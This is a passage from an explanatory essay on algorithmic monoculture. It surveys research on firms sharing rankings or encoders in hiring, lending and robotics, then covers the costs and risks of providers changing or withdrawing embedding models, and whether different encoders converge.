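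The proof starts with an algorithm no more accurate than the firms' own evaluators and gradually improves it. At first, a firm whose rival uses the algorithm prefers its own evaluator, because a fresh ranking is worth more than one the rival has already used. At some accuracy (67% in the example), the firm does equally well with either. But its evaluator is worth less against a rival with the algorithm than against a rival with only an evaluator, so either choice leaves the firm worse off than if neither firm used the algorithm. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate than this, both firms adopt it and are still worse off than if neither had.

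The conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. If firms instead rank candidates by scores with random errors, the result depends on how the errors are distributed. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved the conditions for normally distributed errors with three candidates. With 15 candidates and more frequent extreme errors, they found a case where a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival. In another common model, Plackett–Luce, sharing a ranking makes no difference. The theorem doesn't establish which of these models best describes programs built on an encoder.

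The losses Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated were small. In one case with three candidates, the firms did about 4% worse with the algorithm than with their own evaluators. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average fell from 0.552 to 0.551. But if a bad hire costs more than he or she produces, the firms can go from an overall gain to an overall loss. Kleinberg and Raghavan also point out that firms might find it hard to notice a small, steady loss if no sudden failure draws attention to it.

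### A limit on the loss

*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) gives an upper limit on how much firms lose collectively when each picks its source of advice selfishly. (This is Robert Kleinberg, while the 2021 paper is by Jon Kleinberg.) For any number of firms and sources, the best outcome the firms could reach together is at most twice as good as the worst that can result from selfish choices. In the example the ratio is 0.85 to 0.70, or about 1.2, although the example is too crude to meet all of the theorem's conditions.

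In the best arrangement, each firm would hire a particular person. When firms choose selfishly, an earlier firm may already have hired that person. If the people already hired in this way account for at least half of the best arrangement's value, the selfish firms together have at least half of that value. Otherwise, the people still available when their firm's turn comes account for more than half of it, and each of those firms could hire its person by switching to the source it would use in the best arrangement. Selfish firms switch whenever they would gain by it, so if none of them wants to switch, together they must already be getting at least half of the best total.

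This limit applies when advice is noisy but not systematically wrong, meaning that each source is at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one. If a source can be up to 1/(1 − *δ*) times as likely to get a pair wrong as right, the limit becomes 1 + 1/(1 − *δ*)². For example, the limit is 5 if a source can be twice as likely to get a pair wrong as right. With no restriction on bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms. An encoder that records which hospital a slide came from could cause such errors if a program built on it consistently ranked one hospital's patients too high for a scarce treatment.

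The limit also doesn't measure how good the available advice is. If there were only one encoder on the market, the selfish outcome and the best outcome would be identical and the ratio would be 1, however poor the encoder. The limit therefore offers limited reassurance in a market with few providers, because it covers only how firms use the choices they have.

### Many employers and many applicants

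*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended the analysis to large markets where applicants also choose among employers. Each applicant has a true value *v*, which firms can only estimate. Under monoculture, every firm sees the same estimate, *v* + *X*, where *X* is a random error. When firms evaluate independently, which Peng and Garg call polyculture, firm *i* sees *v* + *Xᵢ*, with its own error. There are fewer jobs than applicants, and every firm ends up with the same minimum score *P*. An applicant gets a job under monoculture if *v* + *X* > *P*, and under polyculture if the highest of the *m* firms' estimates is above *P*.

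As the number of firms grows, firms that evaluate applicants independently hire almost exactly the best ones, provided that extreme errors are rare enough. Weak and strong applicants alike will get a lucky score from some firm, and firms raise *P* until only as many applicants clear it as there are jobs. In one example, a weaker candidate outscores a stronger one in 25% of single evaluations, but the chance that his best score beats hers shrinks toward zero with more evaluations. The result holds even if each firm's own judgement is much noisier than the shared algorithm. Under monoculture, adding firms doesn't help, because they all make the same errors.

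If extreme errors are common enough, an applicant's best score mostly reflects luck, and a large market of independent firms does no better than choosing at random. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* describes this result, which comes from later work by Peng and Garg.

In Peng and Garg's model, the shared algorithm is on average better for applicants and worse for firms. Everyone who gets a job under monoculture gets their favourite employer, because an offer from one firm means an offer from all. Under polyculture, many people have to settle for a firm lower on their list. But under monoculture some strong applicants are more likely to get their first choice and also more likely to end up without a job, so whether they would prefer it depends on how they feel about risk.

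Sending out more applications improves a person's chances only under polyculture, where each application gets a separate evaluation. Polyculture therefore favours people who can afford to apply widely. Peng and Garg cite figures showing that American college applicants who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

### Who gets left out

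None of this addresses the people the shared algorithm misjudges. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue that excluding someone from most of the jobs or loans in a sector is unfair even if the algorithm is accurate overall. An applicant rejected because of one employer's odd rule can apply elsewhere, unless every employer has bought the same rule.

*Algorithmic Pluralism* (Jain, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2023) develops the argument using the legal scholar Joseph Fishkin's idea of a bottleneck, a narrow point through which people must pass to reach opportunities. A bottleneck is more severe if it affects more people and opportunities, and if it is an absolute bar instead of a mild preference. The paper describes an imaginary society where the only route to a good life is a test for becoming a warrior. Giving every child the same training would make the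 test fairer, but it wouldn't help a gifted craftsman, or a gifted warrior whose skills the test doesn't measure. The paper concludes that people need several ways of being assessed as well as several kinds of opportunity.

Manish Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 result, and Brian Hedden reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing an algorithm doesn't change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one either way. An applicant rejected by one firm may still be hired by the next, because once the first firm hires its favourite, the runner-up moves to the top of the list.

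When three candidates compete for one job at each of two firms, each candidate has a one in three chance of missing out, whether the firms share a ranking or rank independently. Candidate C, for example, misses out in two of the six possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible combinations of independent rankings. Under independent rankings, a candidate can even come second on both firms' lists and still not get a job.

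The reply's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that firms fill their vacancies. If ten employers with one vacancy each all interview the same five top scorers, they can fill at most five jobs. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that firms sharing an algorithm do far better if they allow for this crowding than if each interviews the highest-scoring people. Software may not make that adjustment by itself. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites an experiment by Ballestero and colleagues in which language models kept making similar choices even when the rules rewarded them for differing, while people varied their choices. In the paper's own simulation of a freight market, language-model agents began in extreme agreement, and whether that agreement lasted depended on how prices, capacities and ratings responded.

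A shared algorithm can also change who goes without work. If every available algorithm ranked some group at the bottom, using only one would leave a whole group without work, while using a mixture might not. If no algorithm was that biased, a single one couldn't exclude a whole group, but a mixture still could by chance. Hedden and Raghavan see no reason to think either case is more realistic. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect in one algorithm than in the combined effect of many.

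The pymetrics hiring records partly support that last point. Because one vendor held the data for 156 employers, Bommasani and colleagues could check every position. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, which meets the US guideline that a group's rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's. But the overall averages hid a problem: in about 11% of the positions with enough data, the rate for Black applicants fell below the guideline by a statistically significant margin.

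The records also show that the fixed-number argument covers only part of the hiring process. The pymetrics software recommends anyone who scores above 0.5, so the number of people it screens out isn't fixed, even if the number of jobs is. Creel thinks people have a claim to reach a human recruiter. Hedden and Raghavan think reaching one matters little unless it changes who gets the job.

### Decisions without a quota

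The fixed-number reply fails when approving one person doesn't use up a place. Hedden and Raghavan accept this for film awards, since every jury could honour the same actor, and they leave medicine and criminal justice for later work. They treat lending much like hiring because, they argue, lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. That doesn't seem to me to hold for all lending, because a bank that approves everyone below a set level of risk, and can borrow more when demand rises, doesn't have a fixed amount to lend.

 

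Suppose that three such lenders each refuse 10% of sound borrowers and approve 10% of unsound ones, and that everyone applies to all three.

| | Sound borrowers refused by all three | Unsound borrowers approved by at least one |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model | 10% | 10% |
| Three independent models | 0.1% | 27.1% |

With a shared model, a hundred times as many sound borrowers can't get a loan anywhere. More bad loans get through with independent models, because an unsound borrower has three chances to find a lender who makes a mistake. Which outcome is worse depends on what a wrongly refused loan costs compared with a default.

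A second medical opinion works the same way. If two clinics' programs each miss 10% of tumours independently, a patient with a tumour who visits both has a 1% chance that both miss it. If the programs share the flaw that causes the misses, the second visit leaves that chance at 10%. But independent programs also produce more false alarms, since either clinic could raise one.

Many safety decisions are made without a second opinion. Say forty robots use the same streets, and each misjudges one street in ten. On average, four robots fail per street, whether or not they share an encoder. But if their errors are independent, usually only a few will fail on the same street, whereas if they share every error, all forty will fail together on one street in ten. A road crew can move four stranded robots, but forty might block an ambulance. Sharing does harm here only if the damage grows faster than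 the number of robots that fail together.

### Information that nobody collects

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that a single model wastes information. In their simulations, firms hired from 1,000 candidates using estimates with random errors. Firms with independent estimates hired better people than firms that shared one estimate of the same accuracy, because together they had more evidence about each candidate.

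Hedden and Raghavan doubt that real firms get the full benefit of using different models, because that benefit depends on independent errors. *Picking on the Same Person* notes that human recruiters often agreed with one another before they had software, and different AI systems' errors also coincide more often than chance would predict. Hedden and Raghavan also expect competition to help, because a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. That only works if the firm suspects the algorithm is overlooking someone.

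The objection Hedden and Raghavan find most compelling concerns exploration, meaning trying options whose value is uncertain. Suppose one of two suppliers is better, and a long series of customers each pick the one with the better record so far. If the better supplier starts with a few unlucky deliveries, nobody uses it again, so its record never recovers. If the customers belong to several groups that keep separate records, at least one group will probably see the better supplier perform well. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, over a long enough period, society is more likely to end up wrong about which option is better with a single shared record than with several separate ones.

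Hiring forces some exploration because firms can't all employ the same person, so some must try candidates further down the list. Even so, independent firms did better than firms sharing a record in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. The real gap may be smaller, because large platforms deliberately show some uncertain results and customers with varied tastes try different things anyway. A frozen encoder also differs from the shared record in the simulation because it doesn't learn from its customers' results, and each firm using it can keep its own record of what worked.

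### Combining many models into one

As a remedy, Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble, a single model that combines the scores of many models. Every firm would use it, so it would still be a monoculture, but it would draw on all the evidence that independent firms would have had. In their hiring simulations, an ensemble that averaged the firms' estimates did best, with independent firms close behind and a single ordinary algorithm further back. In the exploration simulation, the ensemble also produced better hires over time than independent firms and was about as good at revealing the best candidates.

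Building an ensemble is harder, as they acknowledge. One firm's algorithm might use a personality test and another's social media posts, and each source may add too little for a central developer to pay to collect both. Copying the judgement of hundreds of hiring managers would mean asking all of them about every candidate, which defeats the purpose of automating the decision. Rival firms would also have to share information that gives them a competitive advantage. For the ensemble to explore, somebody has to accept a choice that looks worse today so that others can choose better later.

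An ensemble also can't average away an error that all its members share. Suppose each of 25 firms' estimates has an error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors are independent, averaging the estimates reduces this to 0.1. If half of each error's variance comes from a common encoder, averaging reduces it only to 0.36, and even a thousand firms couldn't bring it below 0.35. If the encoder gives wet and dry roads the same vector, an ensemble of programs that rely on that vector can't tell the roads apart any better than one program can. The ensemble would need different encoders or other sources of information. Training several models on one dataset may not provide enough variety.

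### When firms share only the encoder

Firms that build on a common encoder are less alike than the firms in these models, which receive identical rankings or scores, because they choose their own training data, thresholds and goals. The robot company and the insurer don't compete for the same thing, so neither can leave the other with a worse choice, although both lack any information the encoder discards. When Bommasani and colleagues simulated people applying to every pymetrics position, at least one classifier recommended each person, though all the classifiers used the same kind of game data. Many actual applicants were not recommended for any position they applied to. But if every employer used the same classifier, the people it rejected would get no recommendation however widely they applied.

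In the hiring example, suppose the two firms now train their own ranking programs on a shared encoder. In 80% of cases the encoder records what makes A a good candidate, and each program then ranks A first seven times in eight, independently of the other. In the remaining 20% the encoder loses that information and both programs rank A last. Each program ranks A first 70% of the time, as often as the shared algorithm did. But one of the firms hires A 78.75% of the time, compared with 70% when they shared the whole algorithm. With two unrelated programs of the same accuracy, the figure would be 91%.

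With more firms, the figure would approach 80% but never pass it, because nobody using only this encoder can find A when the information is missing. If the firms also trained on the same data or accepted the provider's default settings, their programs would share more mistakes and the figure would fall back toward 70%.

Firms that are free to build different programs may still build similar ones. In *Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition*, Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues (2023) studied companies that share a representation, train their own predictors and compete for users. They found that a better representation can leave users worse off, because it gives the companies less reason to make their predictors different.

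In their numerical example, three music services each recommend one of two albums, and 60% of listeners prefer the first. If the shared embedding contains no information about listeners, two services recommend the first album to everyone. The third recommends the second album to everyone, because this wins it 40% of the market, and recommending the first would win it only a third. Each service is wrong for at least 40% of listeners, but every listener can find a service that recommends the album they prefer.

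Now suppose a better embedding splits listeners into two equal groups. In one group 40% prefer the first album, and in the other 80% do. A single service could now cut its error rate to 30%. In the first group the services still disagree, so everyone can find a suitable one. In the second group all three recommend the first album, because a service that recommended the other would win only 20% of the group instead of a third. The listeners in that group who prefer the second album, 10% of all listeners, therefore have no service that suits them. In general, with two options and *m* companies, the companies all give the same answer whenever it is wrong for fewer than 1/*m* of the people who look alike in the embedding.

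Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with embeddings from five pretrained image networks, where companies trained linear predictors to classify small pictures. Better embeddings sometimes left users with more errors overall. These results are the closest to the case of a shared encoder, but they depend on the assumption that users tend to pick the company whose prediction is right for them. A listener can do that by trying a few songs, but a patient choosing between two diagnoses usually can't, so disagreement between companies would help the patient less and a more accurate encoder would help more.

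## What happens when the provider changes or withdraws the representation?

Providers replace their encoders, sometimes within two years, and customers can't mix the new encoder's vectors with the ones they have already stored. Even an encoder that is better in every way therefore creates work for everyone who built on the old one. If the provider also switches off the old encoder, customers have to finish that work by the provider's deadline. Almost all the documented cases involve text embeddings.

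### Why old and new vectors don't mix

In a simplified example, an encoder produces vectors of only two numbers, and a law firm uses it to store a lease as (1, 0) and an unrelated employment contract as (0, 1). The provider then releases a new encoder that has learned the same things, but with the axes rotated by 90 degrees, so it encodes leases as (0, 1). When a lawyer searches for leases, the new encoder also turns the query into (0, 1). The query's similarity to the stored lease is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0, the score for texts with nothing in common. Its similarity to the employment contract is 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, a perfect match. The search returns the wrong document without an error message, although each encoder works correctly on its own.

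Programs that read the vectors go wrong in the same way. For example, a linear probe with weights (1, 0) used to score leases 1 and now scores them 0.

Real encoders have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a new one usually changes which inputs are close together as well as where the axes point. If the only difference were a rotation, anyone who worked out the rotation could reverse it.

In a world model, the predictor depends on the encoder too. DINO-WM's predictor was trained to forecast DINOv2's vectors, so a different encoder would give it states unlike any in its training data. A robot company that had to switch encoders would need to retrain the predictor from its original camera images and records of actions, which it couldn't do if it had kept only the vectors.

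### Moving to a new encoder

A company that runs a search system and some classifiers on a hosted encoder has to do roughly the following to move to another:

1. Find the original documents or images. No formula converts old vectors exactly into new ones, so a company that threw away the originals can't get past this step.
2. Re-embed everything with the new encoder, including whatever arrives during the move.
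3. Build a second search index (the data structure that finds nearby vectors quickly) while the old one keeps running.
4. Reset every similarity threshold.
5. Retrain the classifiers on the new vectors, using the old labels.
6. Test the new system on the company's own cases, especially the ones the old system got right.
7. Switch users over, and delete the old index once nobody needs to go back to it.

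Companies can easily overlook their similarity thresholds when a provider changes its encoder. *New embedding models and API updates*, a summary on OpenAI's developer forum, warned that the new models' similarity scores needed new thresholds. Suppose a shop treats two listings as duplicates if they score above 0.9, and the new encoder scores the same pairs at 0.7. The shop would stop finding duplicates even if the new encoder ranked the pairs just as well as the old one.

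Re-embedding can also require more code changes than updating the model's name. According to Google's documentation, developers using its older model specify an embedding's purpose, such as search or classification, in a separate setting, while those using the newer model include it as an instruction in the text. If a program sends a list of texts in one request, the older model returns a vector for each, but the newer one can combine them into a single vector.

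### What it costs to re-embed a billion documents

Google lists its newest embedding model at $0.20 per million tokens, or half that for non-urgent batch jobs. Re-embedding a billion documents of 500 tokens each would therefore cost $100,000, or $50,000 in batches. At OpenAI's listed prices, the same job would cost $65,000 with *text-embedding-3-large* and $10,000 with *text-embedding-3-small*.

Those sums are modest for a company with a billion documents, but they cover only the second step. At four bytes per number, a billion vectors of 3,072 numbers take up 12.3 terabytes, and the company has to store both the old and new sets until it finishes. If its account allows 1,000 documents a second, the embedding takes eleven and a half days. Labour may well cost more than the embedding or the storage. Twenty classifiers that each take an engineer two weeks to retrain and test would need forty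 weeks of work, and a hospital might also have to ask its doctors to check the results.

A small customer might pay very little to re-embed its data but have as many classifiers to retrain as a large customer. For such a firm, having to update the programs built on the old vectors is a much stronger reason to stay with a provider than the cost of new vectors.

### Announced withdrawals

Withdrawing a text encoder can be confusing even when the provider gives notice, as Google did for two of its encoders. In July 2025, in the post that launched their replacement, Google said it would end embedding-001 on 14 August and text-embedding-004 on 14 January 2026. In September, Google moved the end of embedding-001 to October in its release notes. An email to customers, quoted in Drupal's *Older Embedding models will be discontinued on Oct 30, 2025*, gave 30 October as the deadline for switching.

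In *What is the retirement date for text-embedding-004 model?*, a customer asked Google which date was correct, because the email implied October, the July post gave January, and the documentation for Google's cloud platform gave no date. According to the release notes, text-embedding-004 shut down on 14 January, as first announced. The shutdown still surprised some developers. In *404 Not Found error for embedding-001 and text-embedding-004 via v1beta API* (2026), one reported in February that both models had worked until a few days earlier. The reply from Google's side apologised and explained that the old models had been free, used an old architecture and couldn't scale.

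Google could still run text-embedding-004 after ending it on one service. Google Cloud, its separate platform for business customers, lists a model of that name as available until 1 April 2027. Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle* had earlier given a retirement date of 18 November 2025. If both services return the same vectors, a customer could have moved to Google Cloud and avoided re-embedding for more than a year.

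Google has withdrawn models for robots more quickly. Gemini Robotics-ER interprets camera images and plans tasks for robots. It is the closest of Google's withdrawn models to a world model, though it isn't an embedding model. The versions in the table were previews, which providers usually withdraw at shorter notice than finished products.

| Google model | Announced | Shutdown date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
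| embedding-001 | 14 July 2025 | 14 August 2025, then October | 1 month, then about 3 |
| text-embedding-004 | 14 July 2025 | 14 January 2026 | 6 months |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 preview | 14 April 2026 | 30 April 2026 | 16 days |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 preview | 30 July 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 32 days |

Cohere retired its second-generation text encoders on 4 April 2026. Its public notice, *Retirement of Embed v2.0 and Aya Expanse / Vision 8B* (2026), has the same date, though the company also promises to email affected customers. Cohere's *Deprecations* describes the stages a model goes through, from active to shutdown, but sets no minimum notice period.

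OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before shutting down generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, but warns that previews may get as little as two weeks. It can also act faster where safety or compliance requires it. In November 2026, OpenAI listed no embedding models among its coming shutdowns, and it was still selling its ada-002 encoder, released in December 2022.

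OpenAI withdrew its first-generation encoders and told users to move to ada-002 by 4 January 2024. According to OpenAI, ada-002 already accounted for 99.9% of embedding use on its API by then, so the change affected very little traffic, whereas withdrawing ada-002 at that point would have affected nearly all of it.

A mistake in April 2026 gave some idea of how customers would react to a bigger withdrawal. OpenAI emailed developers a list of models it would shut down over the next three to six months, and the list wrongly included text-embedding-3-small, a current encoder. Before OpenAI sent a correction soon afterwards, developers in the forum thread *Open Sourcing text-embedding-3-small after deprecation* called the model critical to their products and asked OpenAI to release its weights. Another developer, in *Deprecation notice*, argued that customers should get a year's notice before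 an embedding model is shut down. A few forum posts can't show how many firms would have struggled, but the complaint about re-embedding years of stored data applies to anyone with a large archive.

### Silent changes

A provider could also alter an encoder without changing its name, and customers worry about this. In *Has text-embedding-3-small changed?* (2026), a developer who got different results on short phrases asked whether OpenAI had altered the model over three days in March. Someone replied that the embedding models hadn't changed in some time and suggested checking the developer's own code. Neither posted measurements, so the exchange isn't evidence of a silent change.

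To check cheaply for changes in the encoder, a customer could save the vectors for a few hundred fixed sentences, embed the same sentences again every night, and compare the two sets. The similarity between each sentence's saved and new vectors should stay very close to 1. A sudden fall would suggest a change in the encoder or in how the customer calls it. This only works if the customer saves the first set before the change.

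Automatic redirection is a more concrete danger. When Google retires a chat model, it often sends requests for that model to its successor, and customers still get answers, though these may differ. If a provider redirected an embedding model to an incompatible one, customers' searches would go wrong without an error message, as the law firm's did. On 6 November 2026, Google redirected an embedding model from the preview of its newest encoder to the finished version. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes* records that the two share an embedding space, so customers didn't need to re-embed anything. Where the spaces differ, the error message that annoyed developers in February is much safer than a redirect.

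### Outages

When a hosted encoder goes down, customers still have their stored vectors but can't embed new queries to search them. OpenAI's ada-002 had a partial outage in February 2023. That June, requests failed for more than an hour because of what OpenAI's *Elevated error rate on text-embedding-ada-002* (2023) calls a "subtle regression". IsDown's *high error rate in text-embedding-3-small* (2026) records about three hours of raised error rates in February 2026. The incident records describe failed requests and do not mention wrong vectors.

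A three-hour outage is short for most businesses, but it is hard to prepare for. When a company's encoder fails, it can't switch to a rival's as it could with a chatbot, because the rival's vectors don't match its index. It would need a second complete index in the rival's embedding space, or a keyword search as a backup. A delivery robot that sent its camera images to a hosted encoder would be worse off, since it needs new vectors constantly.

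### Changes of terms

Providers can also keep a service running but change its price or permitted uses. For example, Google's withdrawn encoders were free, but their successors are free only up to a usage limit.

Restrictions on fine-tuning can matter more. In September 2025 Cohere ended fine-tuning for several language and ranking models and cut off access to the versions customers had already fine-tuned. OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs from its remaining customers on 6 January 2027, and it shuts down each fine-tuned model when it retires the base model. Neither case involves an encoder sold for embeddings, but a firm that fine-tunes on a provider's servers to fix a flaw in the representation can lose the fix in the same way.

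### Making old and new vectors compatible

A provider can train a new encoder so that its vectors remain comparable with the old ones. *Towards Backward-Compatible Representation Learning* (2020) proposed this for large photo collections, where re-embedding every picture can take too long to be practical. In the law firm's case, the provider would penalise the new encoder during training for rotating the axes. But the new encoder then has to remain compatible with the old one's mistakes. According to *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (2023), such methods make the new encoder clearly worse at telling different things apart.

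Commercial providers sometimes design models to share an embedding space. Cohere sells a slower, more accurate encoder and a faster one that are compatible in this way, so a customer can embed its archive with one and its queries with the other. But both belong to the same generation, so this doesn't help customers moving from an older model.

Customers can't retrain a closed encoder, but they can build an adapter, a small program that translates new vectors into the old space. In the two-number example, it would rotate each query back by 90 degrees. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) trained adapters on 20,000 items embedded with both encoders, then searched a million items that only the old encoder had embedded. The best adapter found 98% to 99% as many of the correct texts as full re-embedding would have, and about 98% as many of the correct pictures after a change of CLIP model. When the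 old encoder was a much simpler kind of model, the figure fell to 71.5%.

Those results look excellent, but they don't show whether an adapter would help a company whose old encoder still works. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an adapter is only worth using if it beats the old system. In one of the paper's tests, the old encoder found 83.4% of the relevant passages in its first ten results and the new one found 88.1%. An adapter would have to reach 94.7% of the new encoder's score to match the old one, and the best of the five kinds tested reached 64%. Across 15 pairs of encoders, adapters beat the old encoder for only one pair, two sizes of the same model, and by too little to matter.

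Part of the gap between 64% and 98% probably comes from how the researchers set up their tests. Vejendla used documents as queries and counted whatever the new encoder ranked highest as correct. Zhao and colleagues scored results against passages already judged relevant to each query. An adapter trained on documents may translate other documents well but short questions badly. For customers running ordinary searches, the test by Zhao and colleagues is more relevant.

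They got better results by re-embedding gradually. The old index picks out, say, 50 candidates for each query. The new encoder embeds any of the 50 it hasn't seen before and puts them in order. In the same test, this came within 0.23 percentage points of the new encoder's score after re-embedding 26.4% of the collection. If each query brings up *K* of *N* documents, the share that *m* queries will have forced the company to re-embed is, on average, no more than

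1 − (1 − *K*/*N*)^*m*.

With a million documents, 50 candidates and 7,000 queries, that share is about 29.5%. The real share is usually lower, because popular documents come up repeatedly. But Zhao and colleagues stress that, under any method, a company that wants to delete the old index must eventually re-embed every document and can only choose when to do it.

If a company lacks the budget to re-embed everything, the order in which it re-embeds items matters. *FastFill* (2023) considers a company that can re-embed only 10% of its pictures, and starts with those whose old vectors seem least reliable. *λ-Orthogonality Regularization for Compatible Representation Learning* (2025) starts with pictures whose vectors lie farthest from the average for their category.

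Once the provider switches off the old encoder, a customer can no longer re-embed gradually or follow the usual practice of running the old index while building a new one. Both methods need the old encoder to turn each query into a vector that the old index can search. An adapter still works, because it needs only the new encoder, the stored vectors and a sample of the original documents. The alternative to a 64% adapter is then no embedding search until the rebuild is done, so the adapter may be worth having for a few weeks.

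### Who decides, who hears about it and who tests

The provider decides when to withdraw an encoder, and customers then can't keep using it, even if the replacement is hardly better. In three of the 13 main comparisons by Zhao and colleagues, the old and new encoders scored almost the same. A customer forced to make one of those upgrades would pay for re-embedding and retesting and see no noticeable improvement.

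Providers notify their direct customers, who may not be the people affected. For example, the website software Drupal has an add-on for Google's models that offered only the two encoders Google was about to withdraw. Website owners using it couldn't switch until the add-on's developers added the replacement. People who searched those sites were even less likely to hear about the change.

Customers are also responsible for testing the replacement. OpenAI advises them to run typical requests through both models and compare the results, and Cohere recommends thorough testing well before a shutdown. This is partly unavoidable, because only the customer has the cases that matter to it, and a provider's benchmarks can stay level while results get worse for one region or one kind of patient. But a common deadline pushes many customers toward the same recommended replacement within the same few months,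 so any flaw in it would affect all of them at about the same time.

### When stability and repair conflict

Customers often want to pin a version so they can keep using the exact encoder they tested, but this also preserves its flaws. Suppose the provider of the encoder that confuses wet and dry roads notices the problem and trains a corrected one. The forty delivery firms have about eighty slips a year between them, so they can expect about forty more if the provider keeps the old encoder running for six months while they test the new one. If the provider swaps the encoders overnight, every route planner receives vectors unlike any in its training data, and all forty fleets could misread every street the next morning.

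In that case the firms are better off using the flawed encoder for another six months. If the provider had instead found a backdoor that let attackers steer the robots, shutting the encoder off at once might be right, even if the fleets had to stop. OpenAI's exception for safety allows that. For flaws between these extremes, a provider can publish the flaw immediately, offer the corrected encoder under a new name and run both until a fixed date. Customers could then slow their robots in the rain while they test the new encoder.

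The more closely a corrected encoder has to match the old one, the less it can fix the old one's errors. If the old encoder gave wet and dry roads the same vector *z*, and the new encoder has to keep every picture within a distance *ε* of its old vector, then wet and dry roads can end up at most 2*ε* apart. An adapter that translates back into the old space has a similar limit, because the stored vectors contain no information about which roads were wet. To get the full benefit of the correction, firms have to re-embed their old pictures.

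### Downloaded weights and published vectors

A firm that holds an encoder's weights can keep using the same version for as long as it can run the model. No provider can switch the copy off, and if one hosting company has an outage, another can run the same file and produce matching vectors. This is why developers asked OpenAI to release the weights of text-embedding-3-small. One reply to the request pointed out that a dozen open models already did better at search. That is a good reason to choose an open model for a new project, but it doesn't help with an existing archive, because only the original encoder produces query vectors that match the archive's.

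A provider of downloadable weights, by contrast, can publish a corrected encoder but can't replace the copies people already have, and it often doesn't know who has them. CLIP's most popular files had gone years without a change, so stored vectors stayed compatible with the model, but its blind spots also remained.

When a provider publishes vectors, it does most of the re-embedding itself. If Google built AlphaEarth's next edition with an incompatible encoder, it would have to recompute the vectors for the whole planet, but a forestry agency could look up the new vectors for its surveyed plots and retrain its classifier on them. The agency would still have to test the new maps, and it couldn't mix editions. If it compared a 2025 vector from the old edition with a 2026 vector from the new one, it might conclude that every forest in the country had changed, when only the encoder had changed.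 To keep comparisons over time possible, Google would have to recompute the vectors for every year back to 2017.

Saving the old edition for one region takes little storage. At 64 bytes for each 10-metre square, a country of 92,000 square kilometres, about the size of Portugal, needs 59 gigabytes for each year of data. The agency could then reproduce its old maps whenever someone challenged them. But AlphaEarth's encoder is closed, so the agency couldn't add another year to the old series unless Google published one.

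## Would several providers give independent representations?

A delivery company worried about flaws in its encoder could buy a second one from another provider and stop a robot whenever programs built on the two encoders disagree. If each program misjudges 2% of streets and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 0.04% of streets. If they misjudge the same streets, the second encoder adds nothing. So buying from several providers helps with errors only if their encoders tend to fail in different places. Having different providers does little to ensure this, though having different training data helps more.

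### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

Software engineers tested a similar idea in the 1980s. They hoped to make critical software safer by having separate teams write the same program and using the output that most versions agreed on. For *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities separately write 27 versions of a missile-defence program from one specification, then ran each version on a million test inputs.

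Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent errors would produce. On two of those inputs, eight versions failed. Some parts of the problem were harder to get right. The students shared only the specification, while AI providers often use similar network designs and much of the same public data.

### Why encoders might converge

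*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that capable models represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even if they learn from different data for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's idea of a reality behind appearances. A photograph and its caption record the same world, so a model that learns enough from either kind of data should come to represent that world.

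"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three reasons why different models' representations might converge. A representation that has to serve many tasks must satisfy more constraints, so fewer representations will work. Larger models are more likely to find the best of these, and neural networks tend to settle on simple solutions, which narrows the choice further.

Because two embedding spaces use different coordinates, researchers compare how each space arranges the same inputs. Huh and colleagues list a picture's *k* nearest neighbours in each space and work out what share of the neighbours appears on both lists:

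score = average over pictures of |*N*₁ ∩ *N*₂| / *k*,

where *N*₁ and *N*₂ are the two lists. If four of a photograph's ten nearest neighbours appear on both, it scores 0.4.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks had more similar representations. Language models also matched vision models better as they improved, when tested on pictures and their captions. But the highest score was only 0.16, which means the two kinds of model shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01 with the 1,024 picture-caption pairs used. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement with some noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

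If the hypothesis is right, a company that switched from one leading encoder to another would get much the same description of a street. That is good when the description is accurate, but Huh and colleagues expect larger models to reflect the biases in their training data more exactly, not to remove them. If photographs of wet roads are scarce on the web, several providers' encoders could all represent wet roads badly, and more training on the same web data wouldn't necessarily make the encoders differ.

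### Encoders that learned from different cameras

In *Social-JEPA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of encoders separately on different views of the same things. In one test, the two encoders learned from photographs of toys taken from angles 160 degrees apart. In another, one encoder learned from a car's front camera and the other from its rear camera. Both encoders had the same design and training method, which hides part of an image and predicts that part's embedding, but they shared no parameters.

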